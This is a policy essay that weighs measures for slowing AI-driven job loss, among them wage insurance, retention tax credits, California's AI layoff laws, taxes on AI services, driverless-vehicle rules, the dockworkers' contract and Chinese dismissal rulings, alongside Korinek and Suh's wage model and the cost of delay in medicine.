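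Two studies published by the US Census Bureau are consistent with AI harming early-career workers. *You're (not) Hired* finds that interest-rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, which leaves most of it unexplained. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that new graduates in the fields most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 percent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Gradualists worry more about incumbents than about newcomers, but new graduates have also spent years training.

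Call centres are a useful test of whether AI is reducing employment because chatbots can do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, the first such falls since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, and has lagged behind it since. A general slump in office jobs is therefore an unlikely cause, but the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes in customer service, such as self-service apps.

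Other reports seem to contradict Revelio Labs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) says that the Philippine outsourcing industry, with about 1.9 million employees, is still growing. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok saying AI is "fueling its expansion". Both accounts could be right, since companies may be moving calls from rich countries to cheaper ones while needing fewer agents overall, and the Philippine figure includes other kinds of outsourced work.

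So far these declines are slow enough for attrition to absorb. Call centres have lost about 2 percent of their jobs a year, while 30 percent of their staff commonly leave in a year. US white-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6 percent a year since April 2023, and AI may not have caused all of that. The US economy as a whole lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

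The pace of job losses could change quickly. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic has outlined. Losing one in five white-collar jobs in four years would mean a decline of about 5.4 percent a year. That is nine times the recent rate and not far below the rate in West German coal mining during its first decade of decline.

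### The measures, sorted by instrument

| Measure | Instrument | Status | Limits the pace of adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | None (compensation) | Proposed | No |
| Tax credits for keeping staff | A tax on automation in reverse | Proposed | Slightly |
| Notice of AI layoffs, California (SB 951) | None (disclosure) | Takes effect July 2027 | No |
| Human review of dismissals, California (SB 947) | Duty to keep a person involved | Signed September 2026 | Only for software that dismisses staff |
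| Tax on AI services | Tax | Proposed | Slightly, unless it is very high |
| Rules on driverless taxis and trucks | Ban, licence or staged timetable | Differ by state | Yes |
| US East and Gulf Coast port contract | Negotiated ban | Runs to September 2030 | Yes |
| Chinese rulings on dismissals | None (higher cost of dismissal) | Case by case | Slightly |

The measures that clearly limit adoption apply to vehicles and cranes, which an inspector can see. None of the measures in the table limits how quickly an office may adopt AI.

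Most Americans support slower AI development in principle. In a 2025 Harris poll for Axios, 77 percent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. A Gallup survey that year found that 80 percent wanted safety rules even if the rules slowed development. But neither question was about adoption at work or mentioned higher prices. People who want AI labs to be careful may not want to pay more for insurance so that insurers can keep their clerks.

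### Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that policy can give society time "by slowing down job loss" and supporting the people it affects. He wants society to use that time to work out how people can live meaningful lives if machines do most of the work. He proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants and better ways of matching workers with jobs, and says the country should readily accept the resulting inefficiencies.

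Wage insurance would not slow adoption. If an accountant loses an $80,000 job and takes one that pays $60,000, the insurance covers some or all of the $20,000 difference, and the old employer can automate as fast as before. The insurance might even speed up automation, because insured workers have less reason to resist. Amodei describes a version that pays the whole difference. The accountant would then get $80,000 whether the new job paid $40,000 or $60,000, and so would have little reason to look for the better-paid one. The earlier American scheme for workers over 50 avoided this by covering only part of the loss.

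A tax credit for keeping staff slows adoption, but mostly where AI saves employers little money. If an employee costs $70,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $30,000, replacing the employee saves $40,000, so a $10,000 credit won't change the decision. The credit matters only where the saving is below $10,000. The small taxes in the gradualist models work the same way.

A simple credit also pays for jobs that were never at risk. If an employer with 100 staff would lay off four without the credit and two with it, the government pays for 98 people to save two jobs, at a cost of $490,000 per saved job per year. Limiting the credit to occupations that AI is displacing would make it cheaper, but officials would have to keep the list of those occupations up to date. A credit for existing staff also does nothing for the young people whom employers no longer hire. A credit for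 hiring new graduates would better target the problem seen in the payroll data.

RAISE US is exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people working. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it began with more than $500 million and partnerships with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its chief executive, Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, gives stability as the reason and warns of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) gives a central estimate of 11 million American workers who may have to change occupation in the next decade. Divided among them, the initial funding comes to about $45 each, so it suits experiments better than national support.

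### Disclosure and human review

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed four laws on AI in the workplace on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 951, requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they must already send before large layoffs, relocations and closures. The requirement applies when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring. An employer that sends the notice can still go ahead with the layoffs, so the law does not delay them.

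What employers disclose about AI and layoffs may be unreliable. New York began asking employers in 2025 whether automation was behind their layoffs, and Giella reports that not one notice cited AI in the following year. Over much the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Some may exaggerate AI's role to investors, and others may avoid admitting it on an official form. Under a law that took effect in October 2026, Connecticut also asks employers about AI in layoff notices.

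Under all three state laws, employers answer the question only when they lay people off, so the notices won't show when a firm simply stops hiring graduates. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, might capture such changes. Sara Jacobs, one of its House sponsors, says it would collect data on changes in hiring and retraining as well as layoffs. That would make it more useful than the state laws to anyone who wants to delay adoption only in order to learn.

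The second California law, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Like Oregon's requirement that petrol stations keep an attendant to serve drivers, the law preserves a human role in one task. It slows the automation of disciplinary and dismissal decisions, but employers can still replace a whole accounts department with AI.

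California's Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Newsom wants to go further and has not ruled out a special session on AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), but he leaves office in January.

### Taxes on AI services

In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of their models to the government, which would redistribute it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax the same year. In a 2026 essay, Amodei mentioned taxes on AI companies and on capital gains as ways to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, not as ways to slow adoption.

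A tax could slow adoption by making AI more expensive, but AI gets cheaper so quickly that a modest tax buys little time. If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tax rate of *t* delays the date on which AI reaches any given price by

log(1 + *t*) / log(*r*) years.

For a machine whose price falls by 5 percent a year, a 10 percent tax delays adoption by almost two years. If the price halves every year, the same tax delays adoption by seven weeks, and a one-year delay would require a 100 percent tax. The tax rates in the gradualist models are based on earlier, slower waves of automation, so they would probably slow the adoption of AI much less.

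The calculation assumes that the price of AI determines when a firm adopts it. Many firms spend more on reorganising work and checking the results than on the AI itself, and those costs fall more slowly. A tax on AI services does not apply to them. A tax break for keeping staff on during a reorganisation might therefore delay displacement more than such a tax, though at greater public expense.

### Driverless taxis and trucks

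States have much more control over vehicles. In California a company needs permits to carry passengers without a driver. New York law effectively requires a human at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month after taxi drivers' groups opposed it and it failed to win enough support in the legislature.

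California's legislature has twice passed bills to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. The 2023 bill would have required a trained person on board at least until the state had reported on about five years of testing. The Teamsters, the main truckers' union, supported it as a way to protect jobs and safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed letting companies test heavy self-driving trucks in stages, first with a driver and later without one. Meanwhile, the company Aurora had begun hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston.

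The 2023 bill would have given drivers a few more years to find other work, and it made the end of the restriction depend on evidence about safety. But crash data wouldn't show whether truckers had found other work, so if jobs were the reason for waiting, the bill should have required the state to track employment too.

The evidence that driverless cars are safer is stronger than it was in 2019, when India's transport minister refused to allow them. Researchers at Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company was studying its own product in cities it had chosen, and the result is weak evidence about heavy trucks on motorways. Even so, it can help estimate how many deaths a delay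 would fail to prevent. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars took over 1 percent of driving and prevented 80 percent of the deaths it would otherwise cause, they would save about 320 lives a year.

### The port contract

The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf Coasts bans full automation and requires both sides to agree on other new technology. Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported such limits in December 2024 with an unusually open argument for deliberate slowing. He wrote that the money automation saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused workers.

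The ports may not have given up a better technology. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, though they needed fewer workers. The contract may therefore cost shippers less than its critics claim. It also has a fixed term, but when the two sides negotiate a new contract in 2030, the dockworkers can strike if employers ask for automation. India's bank agreements also expired, but they led to further restrictions.

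### Chinese rulings on dismissals

China's national policy is to speed up AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. But Chinese courts and arbitrators have made it more expensive to dismiss someone because of AI.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company dismissed an employee named Liu after switching from collecting map data by hand to using AI. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an outside event, and that the company could not pass the risk on to Liu. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion about a technology worker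 who had turned down a lower-paid post.

These decisions make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but they do not forbid the technology. An employer that dismisses someone lawfully usually owes one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can ask for the job back or take double the payment. For a worker with ten years' service and a monthly wage of 20,000 yuan, the payment rises from 200,000 to 400,000 yuan. If AI saves the company 15,000 yuan a month, the company would recover the payment in about 27 months instead of 13.

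An employer can avoid the payment by waiting for people to leave, so the rulings encourage attrition. They resemble the New York printers' guarantee more than the Indian limits on bank computers, because they protect current workers while letting the company adopt the technology. They do not help graduates looking for a first job.

### AI spreads without new plant

AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its operators because it needed new exchanges, telephones and sometimes buildings. An employer can give a thousand clerks access to AI in an afternoon. It may still need years to reorganise their work, but it doesn't have to wait for factories to make machines or for old equipment to wear out. These delays often gave earlier generations of workers time to adjust without anyone planning it. Workers facing AI may get less time, which strengthens the case for creating it deliberately.

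A delay is harder to enforce for AI than it was for computers in Indian banks. Unions there could count the banks' machines and limit each one to 256 kilobytes of memory. An inspector who wanted to keep AI out of an accounts department would have to know what every clerk had open in a browser. A company could also send the work to a country without the restriction. Delay is therefore most practical where AI controls something large and visible, or where a licensed professional has to sign off on the result.

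### AI reaches many occupations at once

Displaced Ruhr workers and American switchboard operators did better where nearby employers were hiring. If AI disrupts accountants, call-centre agents and paralegals in the same few years, they will compete for the same openings and training places. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that between 6 and 16 million American workers will have to change occupation in the next decade, depending partly on how fast firms adopt automation. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These are a consultancy's projections, but they support the gradualists' point about bottlenecks.

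Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support, retail and transport. Beraja and Zorzi's case for delay is strongest for people in such jobs because they tend to have little savings.

But broad disruption makes delay more costly. Lehr and Restrepo's tax cost other workers almost nothing when it protected the few who competed with Chinese imports, but far more when it protected everyone in routine jobs. Delaying AI in most office work would probably resemble the second case. Staggering adoption, starting with occupations whose workers can most easily move to other work, seems more sensible than slowing it everywhere by the same amount.

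### AI may also take the jobs that displaced workers move to

In Revelio Labs' data on middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, software or data. AI can already do parts of nearly all these jobs. If it keeps spreading into the occupations workers move to, delaying its adoption by five years may only postpone the same loss.

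Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what would happen to wages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a person can.) They divide all work into small tasks, of which machines can do a growing share, *s*. People do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so workers remain valuable as long as they are scarce in the tasks that only people can do. In one simple version, with one unit of labour and *K* units of capital,

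output = 1 / (*s*² / *K* + (1 − *s*)²)

wage = output² × (1 − *s*)²

These formulas hold while *K* is greater than *s* / (1 − *s*). With less capital, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need. The extra workers compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to 1, which is what a person could earn if no machines existed.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
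|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| 80% | 4 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 8 | 8.3 | 2.78 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 16 | 17.0 | 1.00 |

If machines become able to do 80 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent before firms have built any more of them, output rises by more than half, but the wage falls by about 60 percent. If capital has quadrupled by then, the wage more than doubles instead. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Slower automation helps workers here by letting investment catch up, whether or not they retrain. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek adds that wages can fall when automation is too fast, even if machines never take over every task.

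In the last row, machines can do everything, and the wage drops to 1 no matter how much capital the economy has. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5, and wages collapse in both cases. In a third scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but later recover as investment catches up. A temporary delay suits this third scenario best. Under full automation, slowing down could bring workers significant gains, but the country would give up a growing share of its output for as long as it kept the restriction.

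Korinek and Suh's model has one household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it can't show who becomes poor when wages fall. In practice, many workers own very little capital. That makes a fall in wages more harmful, but it also suggests other remedies, such as the universal capital accounts Amodei mentions, which would give everyone a share in the machines. Korinek and Suh also consider permanently reserving some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would spend part of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. That would give displaced workers new jobs, which a delay alone can't do.

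### AI keeps improving during any delay

AI will be able to do things in three years that it can't do now, whereas diesel locomotives needed firemen no more and no less in 1947 than in 1937. A bookkeeper who spends a three-year delay training as a payroll specialist may therefore finish just as AI becomes good at payroll. German miners could use their eleven years' notice well because nobody expected coal to threaten their next job.

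Because AI keeps improving, it is also risky to freeze adoption and then lift the freeze. Suppose AI becomes able to take over another 4 percent of a country's jobs each year. After a three-year freeze, firms could automate 12 percent of jobs at once, a larger shock than if the government had done nothing. A limit of 3 percent a year would leave a backlog of only 3 percent after three years. If the aim is to spare workers a sudden change, a steady limit is much safer than a freeze, although the backlog still grows until the limit rises or the technology improves more slowly.

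In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, rapid improvement in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. But rapid improvement can make waiting less informative, because lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Good early results also may not last. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. A government that waited for wages to fall before setting up income support could have very little time. Preparing early makes sense in such a case, even if restricting AI early does not.

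### The cost of delay in medicine and science

Delay does the most harm where AI would prevent illness or death. A consumer who waits five years for cheaper bookkeeping loses some money. A government can later compensate a bookkeeper who loses work to AI, but not a patient who dies waiting for a treatment. If AI helped researchers develop a drug that saved 20,000 lives a year, each year of delay would lead to about 20,000 preventable deaths, which is hard to justify by the jobs it might protect.

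Amodei wants to slow job loss but speed up medical progress. He notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. AI could overload this system by producing many more candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity or doses in place of some experiments, so that they can drop unnecessary tests as soon as the predictions prove reliable. Some delay will remain whatever AI can do, because it takes time to see how a treatment affects people.

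The same AI system can both benefit patients and replace human work. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, where two radiologists read each scan. They also had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Not every extra cancer would have become dangerous, but a health service that kept the old method to protect radiologists' jobs would miss some dangerous ones. Many countries have too few radiologists, so keeping the old method there would not protect them from unemployment.

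A government can avoid most of the harm to research and medicine if it restricts only particular uses of AI. Rules on driverless trucks or call centres don't stop a laboratory from using AI to design proteins. A general tax on AI services would affect the laboratory too. The law could exempt research and medical care, but companies would then try to label other work as research. Slowing the development of new models is even harder to limit to particular uses, because a biologist may be waiting for the same model that an insurer would use to replace its claims staff.
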